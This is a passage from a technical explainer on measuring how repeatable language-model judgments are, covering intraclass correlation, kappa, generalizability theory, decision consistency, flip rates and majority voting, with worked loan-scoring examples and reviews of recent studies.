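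*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* reports a similar pattern at a temperature of 0.7. The median ICC for a single answer was 0.93, and for 71% of prompts all the answers were identical. The ICC ranged from 0.53 for Phi-4-mini to 0.96 for Qwen3-Next.

When the judgment is a category, such as "reject" or "shortlist", researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

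κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often the model uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of judgments, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 résumés and shortlists 50 on each run. Two runs that picked their 50 at random would agree on 90.5% of the résumés (0.95² + 0.05²), nearly all of them rejections. If the actual runs agree on 95%, only 25 of the 50 people on one shortlist are also on the other, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.47 (0.045/0.095).

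A few disagreements can lower kappa sharply in such lopsided data even when raw agreement remains high, so it is best to report both.

*Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) reports both an ICC and Fleiss' kappa for four models that scored 122 short case summaries written by medical students about virtual patients. The models scored six components of each summary, two as 0 or 1 and the other four as 0, 1 or 2. Each model scored every summary five times with each of four prompts, at temperature 0. The tests were run in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since surpassed all four. The table gives the range across prompts. The published ICCs describe the mean of five runs, so the third column gives them converted to single-run values with the reversed Spearman–Brown formula.

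| Model | ICC, mean of five runs | ICC, one run (converted) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92–0.99 | 0.70–0.95 | 0.59–0.94 |
| Mistral Large | 0.92–0.98 | 0.70–0.91 | 0.66–0.91 |
| Mistral 7B (compressed) | 0.88–0.92 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.32–0.52 |

The published ICC for Mistral 7B suggests good to excellent reliability, but its kappa is only fair to moderate. That much variation is surprising for a model that gave very short answers at temperature 0 on a single GPU. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a high ICC with a low kappa points to a systematic bias, with the model's scale anchored differently from the experts'. This is hard to accept, because both coefficients are calculated only from the model's own repeated scores, not the experts'.

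A simpler explanation is that the ICC describes an average of five runs, while kappa describes single runs. Converting the ICC to its single-run form closes about half the gap. Much of the rest probably arises because Fleiss' kappa counts scores of 1 and 2 as a full disagreement, while the ICC counts them as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 2. With only two categories this difference disappears, and the single-run, one-way ICC nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

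Stable models were not necessarily accurate. With the plainest prompt, Claude gave nearly the same scores on every run, but only 59% of those scores matched the experts'. Mistral Large was less stable but reached 77% with its best prompt.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found lower consistency in three open-weight models that judged other models' writing. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for missing data and can count small disagreements less than large ones. When the models judged whether a summary was faithful to its article, alpha over three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61% of those comparisons.

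Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in these figures. This is expected, because alpha describes the agreement between single runs, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise. But the ICC of a mean rises with every run averaged, so a vendor with a mediocre model could reach almost any threshold by averaging more runs in the test than customers will use.

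Taking a majority vote of three Qwen3 runs raised balanced accuracy on the summaries slightly, from 79.4% for a single run to 80.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Turning sampling off made the verdicts repeatable, but balanced accuracy was 79.2%.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Because model calls cost little, researchers may be tempted to count every run as a separate observation, which can overstate the significance of small differences. In *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, accepted or rejected 30 medical abstracts. The original researchers had attached each abstract to 30 universities in turn, ten each from a top, middle and low tier, and had run each of the 900 combinations 250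 times, for a total of 225,000 decisions. GPT-3.5 accepted 38.4% of the abstracts with a top-tier university, 37.5% with a middle-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one. If all the decisions are treated as independent, even these small differences are highly significant (p < .001 for top against middle).

Gallo and colleagues estimated an ICC of 0.69 within the combinations. The effective sample size of n runs on one case is

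n / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

so 250 runs were worth 250/172.8, or 1.45 independent observations. Counting them as 250 inflated the sample more than 100-fold. With a model that accounts for the repeats, the odds ratio for top against middle tier went from 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.06, to 1.07, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.22. The difference was no longer significant (p = .27). This does not show that GPT-3.5 was unbiased. By Gallo and colleagues' calculation, a design like this had only a 33% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

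All the runs on a case share its true score, so repeating them only measures that one score more precisely. Other researchers had argued that repeated answers might count as independent samples because the model's output is random, but that randomness makes only the errors independent. As the number of runs grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ICC, which here is also 1.45, so more runs per combination would have added practically nothing.

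The ICC depends as much on how widely applicants differ as on the noise between repeated runs. A lender that scores 50 files 200 times each can measure the noise on those files very precisely, but it has only 50 applicants from which to estimate how much applicants differ. With the same 10,000 calls, it could score 2,000 files five times each. That would still measure the typical noise well, and it would give a far better estimate of the differences between applicants.

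## Generalizability theory and the separation of runs, prompts and models

The equation X = T + E has only one error term, so the effects of everything that varied during a retest go into E, and the effects of everything the lender held constant, such as the prompt or the model, go into T. Two lenders can use the same model on the same files and report different reliabilities because one of them also reworded the prompt between runs.

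Generalizability theory divides measurement error by source. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and most of the studies below follow Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

### Facets, and crossed and nested designs

Every design starts with an object of measurement, which is whatever the scores describe. For a lender, the object is the case being judged. A facet is a condition of measurement that can vary and add error, such as the run, the prompt wording or the model. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* uses the example of a writing exam, in which the students are the objects of measurement and the essay topics and raters are facets.

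With prompts and runs as facets, the score of a loan file has five parts:

score = overall average + case + prompt + case-by-prompt + run

The lender wants to know the case part. The prompt part is how much a wording raises or lowers the scores of all files alike, and the case-by-prompt part is the wording's particular effect on one file. For example, a prompt that mentions "stable employment" might lower a freelancer's score by six points and leave salaried applicants' scores unchanged. The run part is the variation that remains when the same file goes through the same prompt again.

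A file's universe score is its average score over all the prompts and runs that the lender would accept as equivalent. It is broader than the true score, which is defined for a single configuration.

In a crossed design, the model scores every file with every prompt, so a prompt that produces higher scores raises every file's score equally and doesn't distort the ranking of applicants. In a nested design, each file has its own prompts, as might happen if every loan officer wrote their own instructions. A high score could then come from a strong file or from a prompt that produces higher scores, so differences between prompts would distort the ranking.

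Any facet can count as random or fixed, just as the runs behind an ICC can, and the choice can greatly change the result. With three topics and two raters, the same data from NCME's writing exam give a reliability of .74 if the topics are random and .88 if they are fixed. Some students do better on some topics than on others, and this variation counts as error if the topics are random but as part of what the exam measures if they are fixed.

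### Estimating the variances

A generalizability study (G study) estimates how much variance each source contributes. Suppose the lender puts 200 files through five prompts and runs each combination twice, making 2,000 calls. As with the ICC, the lender calculates a mean square for each source and uses the mean squares to estimate the variances. In the table, C is the variance between cases, P the variance between prompts, I the case-by-prompt interaction and R the variance between runs.

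| Source | Mean square | What it estimates | Resulting variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 16 | R | R = 16 |
| Case-by-prompt | 56 | R + 2I | I = (56 − 16) / 2 = 20 |
| Prompts | 3,656 | R + 2I + 400P | P = (3,656 − 56) / 400 = 9 |
| Cases | 1,056 | R + 2I + 10C | C = (1,056 − 56) / 10 = 100 |

Each multiplier is the number of scores in the corresponding average. For example, each prompt's average includes 400 scores (200 files times two runs). Real data won't give such round numbers, and chance can produce a negative variance estimate, which analysts usually set to zero.

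The estimate for prompts is much less precise than the others because it is based on only five wordings. If prompt effects are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 9 is about 3 to 75. With three prompts it would be about 2 to more than 300, and adding files would barely narrow it. Intervals can also be very wide when there are few objects of measurement. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five AI models across four safety benchmarks and four kinds of surrounding software, and estimated reliability at 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

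### Choosing between more runs and more prompts

A D study (decision study) uses these variances to predict the reliability of designs that the lender has not tried yet. It produces two coefficients. For p prompts and r runs of each prompt, they are

generalizability coefficient = C / (C + I/p + R/(p × r))

dependability coefficient = C / (C + P/p + I/p + R/(p × r))

The generalizability coefficient, like the consistency ICC, describes how reliably the scores rank files that all went through the same prompts. The dependability coefficient, like the agreement ICC, also counts shifts in the level of the scores (here, P) as error. A lender with a fixed cut score needs the dependability coefficient if the results are to hold for other prompts.

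| Design | Calls per file | Generalizability | Dependability | Standard error of the level, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 6.7 |
| One prompt, ten runs | 10 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 5.5 |
| Five prompts, two runs each | 10 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 2.1 |

A retest at a single prompt would have given 0.88 for the first of these designs. A file that suits the prompt gets a good score every time, so the retest can't separate C from I and counts both as real differences between files: (100 + 20) / (100 + 20 + 16) = 0.88. The estimated standard error would also have been 4 points instead of 6.7.

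More runs of the same prompt reduce only R, so the generalizability coefficient could not exceed 100/120, or 0.83, even with infinitely many runs. Spreading the same ten calls over several prompts reduces all the errors at no extra cost per applicant, though the lender has to write and check the additional prompts once.

The answer depends on the variances, so a lender should not copy this allocation without a G study of its own. If I and P were close to zero, ten runs of one prompt would be as good as one run of each of ten prompts. The study also has to estimate the variance from each source separately. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, proposes a D study to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions or more models. But its reported variances come from a simpler calculation that treats each pairing of model and prompt as one unit,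 which can't separate the model's variance from the prompt's.

### How much the choice of model matters

In the studies that varied the model, the choice of model often mattered at least as much as the case. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different providers score the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers talk to financial analysts. The models received identical instructions for 13 measures, including sentiment, clarity and political risk. On average, differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variance. Another 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores overall than others, and the remaining 32.2% combined run noise with differences in how the models scored particular texts.

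Measures differed widely around these averages. Texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment but only 13% in integrity. They accounted for just 4% in the share of words that name specific things, such as people, dates and amounts of money, although this measure sounds purely mechanical. The models had to count the words themselves, and their totals ranged from about a tenth to more than twice the true number. Replacing these totals with the true ones raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47.

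Some of the disagreement was about what the measure meant. In one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and gave a political-risk score of 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen mentioned the same discussion and gave 0.00. Rerunning either model probably wouldn't close such a gap. Agreement was slightly lower when both models in a pair gave relatively high confidence ratings, so those ratings didn't help resolve the disagreement.

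Averaging across all seven models gave a mean generalizability coefficient of 0.84 and a mean dependability coefficient of 0.72. For the measure of uncertainty in managers' answers, the coefficients were 0.90 and 0.65, so the seven-model average would rank companies well but would be poorly suited to a fixed threshold. A lender that uses only one model does not get the benefit of this averaging.

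The seven models were inexpensive and chosen in November 2025. Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated three measures on 250 calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two providers rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the word-counting measure and from 0.68 to 0.73 for clarity, and barely changed for sentiment (0.91 to 0.92). The newer models still can't replace each other on measures less clear-cut than sentiment.

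*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also found that the choice of model was the largest source of variance. Three models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5%.

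The wording of a lender's prompt may still matter, because Messing's percentages describe the variance of the average over all 141 responses. Averaging over thousands of calls nearly removes run noise from that figure, but Messing reports that the noise is large for a single response, and a loan applicant gets a single judgment. The small prompt effect is also an average over all responses, so it is little evidence of how a wording affects the judgment of one particular file.

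Another of Messing's results is closer to the lender's situation because it concerns individual judgments. On 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on, a single model scoring on a 1–5 scale agreed with the human voter 67.0% of the time. Averaging the scores across three models and five prompts raised agreement to 72.5%. When the models picked the better answer instead of scoring each one, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

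### When the case itself can vary

High agreement between raters can also hide variation in what the applicant submits. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), 30 students each wrote two stories and two email replies for the AP Chinese exam, an American test that can earn students college credit. Two trained human raters and seven AI models marked all 120 texts. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the AI raters.

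Most of the AI raters' deficit came from disagreement over particular essays. They differed less than the humans in average strictness, but more in how they ranked the students. The comparison is somewhat unfair to current AI, since the seven raters ranged from the very old ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none is close to today's models. It also measures agreement between different models, not the consistency of any one model.

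The more lasting finding is that reliability was lower when the task was treated as random rather than fixed. For email replies, it fell from 0.65 to 0.29 with one AI rater and from 0.85 to 0.54 with one human rater. A student who wrote a good reply to one email often wrote a worse reply to another, so agreement about the first reply doesn't show how well the student would do on the second. An employer that scores a single cover letter likewise cannot tell whether the applicant would write another equally well.

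Adding raters didn't always improve reliability. For email replies, one human and one AI rater together were more reliable than one human and two AI raters, because the second AI rater reduced the human's weight in the average from a half to a third.

### Why more questions do not remove a model's own error

An employer might try to make its scores more reliable by having the model answer 30 questions about each résumé instead of ten. This helps with errors that differ from question to question, but not with a model's general tendency to overrate or underrate a particular applicant. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the equivalent problem in AI benchmarks, where the object of measurement is an AI system and another model judges its answers. With one judge, the generalizability coefficient can't exceed

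variance between systems / (variance between systems + system-by-judge variance)

however many questions the benchmark contains, because every question goes to the same judge. Replace "system" with "applicant" and the formula applies to the employer. It also has the same form as the limit of 0.83 for a lender that keeps rerunning one prompt.

Anand estimated the limit from about 350,000 judgments, with up to nine judges scoring each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. For MT-Bench, a well-known set of conversation tasks, the limit was 0.600 with all nine judges, which included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the limit was 0.798, and a coefficient of 0.8 required five judges at 30 questions. On the other three sets of questions, the limit with current models was between 0.829 and 0.929, so a single judge can be enough for some sets of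 questions.

Better instructions sometimes helped more than additional judges. When Anand replaced a generic scoring rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Having judges compare two answers instead of scoring one raised the limit to 0.986, although this estimate comes from only 11 systems. The comparisons also introduced a new error, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

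Another proposal is to rotate the judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five judges each score an equal share of the answers, so that their differences in strictness cancelled out in the benchmark average. At the same cost, the top-ranked model under rotation differed from the full panel's choice 20% of the time, compared with 51% for a single judge. Rotation works well for benchmarks, but loan applications would need a score from every judge to be fair to applicants. If only one judge scored each application, the lender's average score would be stable, but some applicants would get a strict judge and others a lenient one.

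Reliability figures calculated across the questions, such as Cronbach's alpha or its yes-or-no version, KR-20, can also mislead employers. They are convenient because they need only one run and no answer key. In Zhu's (2026) *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts, 4.72% of which were wrong, and would have been 0.5231 for a judge that made no errors. The coefficient mostly reflected the combination of answers and checklists. In simulations with the model's error rate held constant, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

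### Whether prompts and models are a random sample

The formulas for a random facet assume that the prompts in the study are a random sample from some larger set. But no list of equivalent prompts exists for a lender to sample from. In practice, somebody writes a handful of variants, and the estimated variance depends on how different that person makes them.

Researchers also disagree about which prompts belong in the set. Messing accepts only variants with the same task, answer format and level of reasoning, and would treat a switch from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning as a separate design choice. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) counts plain prompts, step-by-step prompts and prompts with simulated document retrieval as samples of the strategies people commonly use. Either approach can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. A lender that has settled on step-by-step reasoning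 needs the narrow set, while a regulator that wants to know what lenders in general would get from a model needs the broad one.

One careless prompt can greatly increase the share of variance attributed to prompts. When Messing tested models on multiple-choice questions, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt for breaking the format rule, which makes sense for estimating the effect of good prompts. But an employer that lets each recruiter write their own prompt should test prompts with the kinds of mistakes recruiters make.

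The case for treating models as a random facet is even weaker. Only a few companies build leading models, and customers choose among them deliberately. Messing therefore treats models as fixed, as *CyclicJudge* does with its panel, while Boustanifar and Mansouri treat their seven as draws from a larger population when they calculate dependability. A lender checking whether its own scores are repeatable should treat its model as fixed. Treating models as random is useful for finding out whether a score depends on the applicant or mainly on which model the lender bought. In that case the report has to name the models, since Anand's results for MT-Bench changed from 0.600 to 0.798 depending on which judges were included.

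### What a lender with one configuration can ignore

A lender that uses one prompt for everyone can ignore how generous the prompt is, as long as it sets the cut score from that prompt's scores. It can't reuse that cut score with a new prompt. With a variance of 9 between prompts, two wordings typically differ by √(2 × 9), or 4.2 points, which shifts every applicant's score.

The case-by-prompt variance is harder to dismiss. Once the prompt is fixed, this variance becomes part of the true score, so 0.88 is the right figure for how consistently the lender's system would score the same files tomorrow. But with that prompt, the freelancer loses six points on every run. With a variance of 20, such effects are typically about 4.5 points, slightly more than the run noise. The lender can leave them out when claiming repeatability, but has to include them when claiming that any reasonable wording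 would have given the applicant a similar score.

Removing randomness makes sensitivity to prompt wording easier to overlook. If the lender ran a fully deterministic system like Suzuki's and the other variances stayed the same, test-retest reliability would be exactly 1, but the generalizability coefficient over prompts would still be 0.83. Zhu points out that a study can measure this sensitivity, even in a deterministic judge, by varying the wording but not by repeating one prompt.

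The serving route may matter less than the model. Anand collected judgments from the same model through two providers and found that the variance from the route was 1.4% to 5.0% of the disagreement between different current models. But Anand tested only one model on one kind of task, and Suzuki saw a clear difference between routes in how often another model changed its citations.

### Why a single run cannot measure its own noise

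If the lender runs each file once with each prompt, it can estimate only the sum of run noise and case-by-prompt effects, which is 36 in the example. From that sum it can calculate the reliability of one prompt and one run (0.74), but not whether more runs would help. If all 36 were run noise, ten runs of one prompt would raise the coefficient to 0.97. If none of it were, the coefficient would stay at 0.74. The actual figure is 0.82, which the lender could have found only by repeating runs.

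The lender can't estimate any error from a single run of a single prompt, because it has only one score per file and can't tell how much of the spread is real. According to NCME, Brennan calls this "the problem of one": when a study includes only one condition of a facet, that facet's variance can't be estimated separately, and the resulting reliability figures are biased. The seven-provider study has a milder version of this problem because each model scored each text only once. Its 32.2% could in principle be mostly noise or mostly stable disagreement, although the models ran at temperature 0 and cases like Best Buy's tariffs suggest that much of it was stable.

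The lender needs repeated runs to measure the noise, but may not need them to score real applicants. Anand used three runs per judgment to estimate the variances, then found that the best use of every budget examined was to add judges and questions and run each judge once per question.

Each repeated run must also produce a new response from the model. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the models cached responses and returned them when a request was repeated. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were byte-identical copies, so the run noise appeared to be zero. Anand noticed only because the response identifiers had been logged. A lender whose retest shows no variation should check its logs for cached responses.

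## Decision consistency and how often the outcome changes

A loan applicant who is approved or rejected may well want to know whether the same file could have had the other result. Intraclass correlations and generalizability coefficients don't show this, because they don't take the cut score into account. A noisy model whose applicants nearly all score far from the cut can make more stable decisions than a fairly precise model with many applicants close to it.

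### Consistency, accuracy and the flip rate

Decision consistency is the probability that a case gets the same decision on two independent measurements. Decision accuracy is the probability that the decision from one measurement matches the decision the true score would give. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe accuracy as closer to validity. But a true score can be wrong, so a lender could have perfect decision accuracy in this sense and still approve the wrong people.

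The flip rate describes a single case. It is the share of runs that depart from the case's most common verdict. If a model passes a file on 84 of 100 runs, the flip rate is 16%. The chance that two runs disagree is higher, because either of them can be the odd one out. With p as the probability of passing:

flip rate = the smaller of p and 1 − p

chance that two runs disagree = 2 × p × (1 − p)

For this file, the second figure is 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 27%. Researchers use "flip rate" for both quantities, so readers have to check the definition before comparing two papers.

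The lender's model has a standard error of 4 points and a cut score of 70. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing depends only on how far the true score is from the cut.

| True score | Chance of passing | Flip rate | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 71 | 60% | 40% | 48% |
| 72 | 69% | 31% | 43% |
| 74 | 84% | 16% | 27% |
| 78 | 98% | 2% | 4% |

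The last two columns are the same for files equally far below the cut.

To find the effect on all applicants, the lender also needs to know how many are near 70. Suppose the true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. About 177 of every 1,000 applicants then pass on the first run. On a second run, 55 of those 177 (31%) fail and about 55 others pass. So 11% of all applicants get a different decision, and decision consistency is 89%. The number of approvals hardly changes between the runs, so a lender that monitors only its approval rate won't notice these changes. The ICC for this model is 0.86, which is good on Koo and Li's scale.

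Decision accuracy is about 92%. Of 1,000 applicants, 47 pass with a true score below 70 and 30 fail with a true score of 70 or more.

A high consistency figure can be misleading when few applicants pass. If the lender raised the cut score to 85, only about 1% of applicants would pass, and about 99% would get the same decision twice. But roughly half of those who passed would fail on a second run. When so few pass, the share of passing applicants who would pass again is therefore more informative than overall consistency.

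When the standard error is small compared with the spread of applicants, the share of decisions that change is about 1.13 times the standard error times the share of applicants per point at the cut. Around 70, each point contains about 2.4% of the applicants and the standard error is 4 points, which gives the 11% (1.13 × 4 × 2.4%). Averaging three runs each time reduces the standard error to 2.3 points, but the share of changed decisions only falls to about 6%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing that share to 1% would take about 120 runs per file.

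### Running twice and counting

The direct way to measure decision consistency is to judge the same cases twice and count how many get the same decision. Testers seldom do this with people because, as Lee and Harris explain, it doubles the testing time and may require a second form of the test. Psychometricians have therefore developed ways to estimate consistency from a single administration of the test.

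Subkoviak's 1976 method treats each person's proportion of correct answers as an estimate of their true score. Suppose a candidate answers 8 of 10 questions correctly and the pass mark is 7. If the chance of answering any question correctly is 80%, the binomial distribution gives an 88% chance of passing another similar test. The chance of passing both or failing both of two such tests is 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. Averaging this figure over all candidates gives the consistency of the test.

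Many scores aren't simple counts of right answers. Livingston and Lewis (1995), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Test Scores*, extended this type of calculation to them by computing an effective test length. This is the number of equally difficult right-or-wrong questions that would give the same reliability as the actual score:

effective length = ((mean − minimum) × (maximum − mean) − reliability × variance) / (variance × (1 − reliability))

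For the lender, whose observed scores average 60 on a 0–100 scale, the effective test length is (60 × 40 − 100) / 16, or about 144 questions. The method then estimates the distribution of the candidates' true scores and uses the binomial distribution to predict how each candidate would score on another test of that length. In their earlier report, *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (1993), Livingston and Lewis found that the estimated percentages were within one point of the actual values in most cases.

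The figures for the lender come from a simpler method, the normal approximation, which assumes that the scores from two runs follow a joint bell curve with a correlation equal to the reliability. Lee and Harris report that the method works well even when real scores don't follow that curve. They also recommend using a reliability coefficient that counts absolute error, such as the agreement ICC.

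These shortcuts don't suit language models, which also make them largely unnecessary. Livingston and Lewis's method needs a reliability coefficient, which testers usually get by comparing a candidate's answers to different questions. A model that returns one number per loan file provides nothing to compare, so the lender has to repeat runs anyway. If the model fills in a checklist instead, the calculation is possible, but as Zhu points out, the result describes whether a pass would survive another sample of checklist items and is little evidence of whether the judge is right.

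Repeating the judgment also costs little. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, spent about $33 on two pilot studies totalling roughly 3,700 judgments, or just under a cent each. Sometimes an organisation has already processed the same data twice. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), about 15,000 child welfare records appeared in two data extractions. The model had classified them in separate runs with the same prompt and settings, so the researchers only had to compare the results.

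Two runs per case are enough to estimate how often decisions change across a group, but they show very little about any one applicant, because a file that passes 84% of the time will still get the same verdict on both runs 73% of the time. Identifying the unstable files takes more runs per file, or a score that shows how close each file is to the cutoff.

### Fifty verdicts on the same question

In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated the same judgments often enough to measure flip rates for individual cases. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of answers to 29 tasks in 10 categories, including coding, ethics and writing. Each model compared each pair 50 times, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie, and scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The main experiment used a temperature of 1, the default.

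The average flip rate across both judges was 13.6%. Most questions were more stable than that, and a minority were much less so.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Questions with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
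| ICC of a single score | 0.58 | 0.77 |

On one reasoning question, the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the runs, so the verdicts in the other 56% differed from it. That share could exceed 50% only because ties counted as a third verdict.

Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven judgments would change on a rerun, but one in seven is the share of runs that depart from the usual verdict. The chance that two runs disagree must be higher, between 14% and 24% depending on how those departures are distributed among the questions.

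Flip rates by category differed between the judges. GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 39% on coding and 0% on ethics, while GPT-4.1-mini had 22% on coding and 27% on ethics. Most categories had only two to four questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions, for a kappa of 0.51. On a subset of 10 questions, Yagubyan tried a second prompt that was meant to be equivalent, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons.

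The study provides limited evidence about other systems. Both judges are small, old models from one provider, and with only 29 questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate runs from 7.7% to 19.4%. Yagubyan also chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The flip rates therefore apply to close cases, like the lender's applicants between 66 and 74, and would presumably be much lower for a typical mix of strong and weak files. Range restriction probably also explains the low ICCs, since nearly all the answers scored close to the top of the scale.

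The flip rate also measures a mixture of repeatability and reproducibility across answer orders, because Yagubyan randomised which answer came first and the request therefore changed between runs. A judge that always preferred the first answer would have a flip rate near 50%, even if it always gave the same verdict on identical requests. At temperature 0, one question still had a flip rate of 50% with GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching at the provider, but if the order was still random, an order effect would produce the same pattern.

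### Newer models and decisions near the threshold

Ayyagari's main study avoids the order problem by keeping each request fixed. Four judge models compared answers from ten models with a reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the chance that two runs disagree. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests. Across the four judges, it ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the judges ran on Google's cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not rule out that the platform sometimes returned stored responses, so the real rates may be higher.

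The 5% average again combines many stable cases with a few unstable ones. Gemini gave the same verdict on all ten runs for about seven comparisons in eight. On the rest, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, with the ten verdicts typically splitting between 8–2 and 7–3. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, and its top three and top five were the same on every run. Similarly, a lender could see a steady approval rate every week while individual applicants' results change.

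More capable models also change their verdicts on harder judgments. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents simulated financial data and asked them to build a forecasting model and decide whether it would beat the historical average. Across 40 datasets with three runs each, two runs on the same dataset reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. These agents wrote and ran their own analyses, so they had many more chances to diverge than a model that reads one file and returns a score. The datasets were also deliberately difficult, with a weak signal or none.

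Instability is concentrated near the threshold, and the clearest evidence for this comes from decision models, which return a verdict with a probability instead of written text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one such model, Jev, five times on a set of judgments about whether answers met given criteria. On the RiceChem questions, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once. Every change occurred where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. A language-model judge called Luna judged 82 cases twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71 of them.

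*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five decision models by sending each one the same 50 comparisons twice. Four models made the same choice both times on every comparison, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. Their probabilities still changed between runs, by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points on average and by 11 points at most. A lender that approved every file above a cutoff probability would therefore still see some decisions change, but it could tell from a single run which files were at risk, because their probabilities would be near the cutoff.

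### What majority voting can and cannot settle

A lender can also run the model several times and take the most common verdict. This works well when the model clearly favours one verdict. The chance that at least two of three runs pass a file is

p³ + 3 × p² × (1 − p)

For the file with a true score of 74, voting raises the chance of a pass from 84% with one run to 93% with three and more than 99% with eleven.

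For a true score of 71, the chance of passing by majority vote rises from 60% with one run to 65% with three and 75% with eleven. Reaching 95% takes about 67 runs, or about 270 if the true score is 70.5. At exactly 70, the chance stays at 50% regardless of the number of runs. An odd number of pass-or-fail votes always produces a verdict, but if the vote is 6–5, a second round of eleven could easily reverse it. The lender should at least record the vote count with the verdict.

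Yagubyan's results follow the same pattern. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took about 3 runs on average, and 95% took 11. For the 15 questions with a flip rate of at least 10%, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs weren't enough for 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 as the number for 95% on these questions, but its results section gives more than 50.)

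The 50-run majority is uncertain on close questions. Yagubyan notes that at least 33 of 50 runs must agree before the result differs significantly from an even split. A 28-vote majority is therefore a weak reference point, and a smaller vote that matches it does not necessarily reflect the model's real preference.

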